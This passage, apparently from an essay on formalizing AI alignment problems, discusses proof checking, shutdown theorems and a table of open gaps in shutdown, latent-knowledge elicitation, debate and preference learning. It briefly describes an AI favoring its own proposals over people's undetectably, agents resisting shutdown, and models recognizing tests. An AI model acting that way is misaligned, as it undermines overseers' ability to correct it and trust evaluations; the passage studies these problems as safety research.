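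Choosing good definitions is harder to hand over to AI, because Lean can check a proof but not whether a definition captures what people mean. An AI system that helped researchers choose definitions might also favor its own proposals over better ones from people, and checking proofs would not reveal this.

Fast proofs could still speed up the search for definitions by exposing bad ones. The shutdown conditions date from 2015, and Thornley's theorems explaining why ordinary agents can't meet them came nine years later, in 2024. An AI system might have found that obstacle in a day. With such a system, researchers could propose a definition, learn overnight that it fails, and try another. This would only expose flaws that someone can express as a theorem, so it wouldn't help when a definition is consistent but leaves out something people care about.

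The table lists the main gap in each problem's specification. It leaves out the test of success, which is in doubt for every problem once models can recognize that they are being tested.

| Problem | Precise statement | Proved or built | Main missing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 2015 | Theorems on which agents resist; a design with a bound on failures; small trained agents | Laws of change: which preferences training produces |
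| Eliciting latent knowledge | 2021, with a formal conjecture in 2025 | Counterexamples to many proposals | Dependence of measurements on the unknowns: which internal numbers mean what |
| Debate | 2018 | Theorems for ideal debaters, and since 2025 a defense against obscure false arguments | Error statistics: how human judges go wrong |
| Guaranteed safety | 2024 | Proofs for narrow systems with simple models | Laws of change for the wider world, and a criterion for harm |
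| Learning from preferences | 2017 | In widely used products since 2022 | Criterion: approval stands in for what people want |
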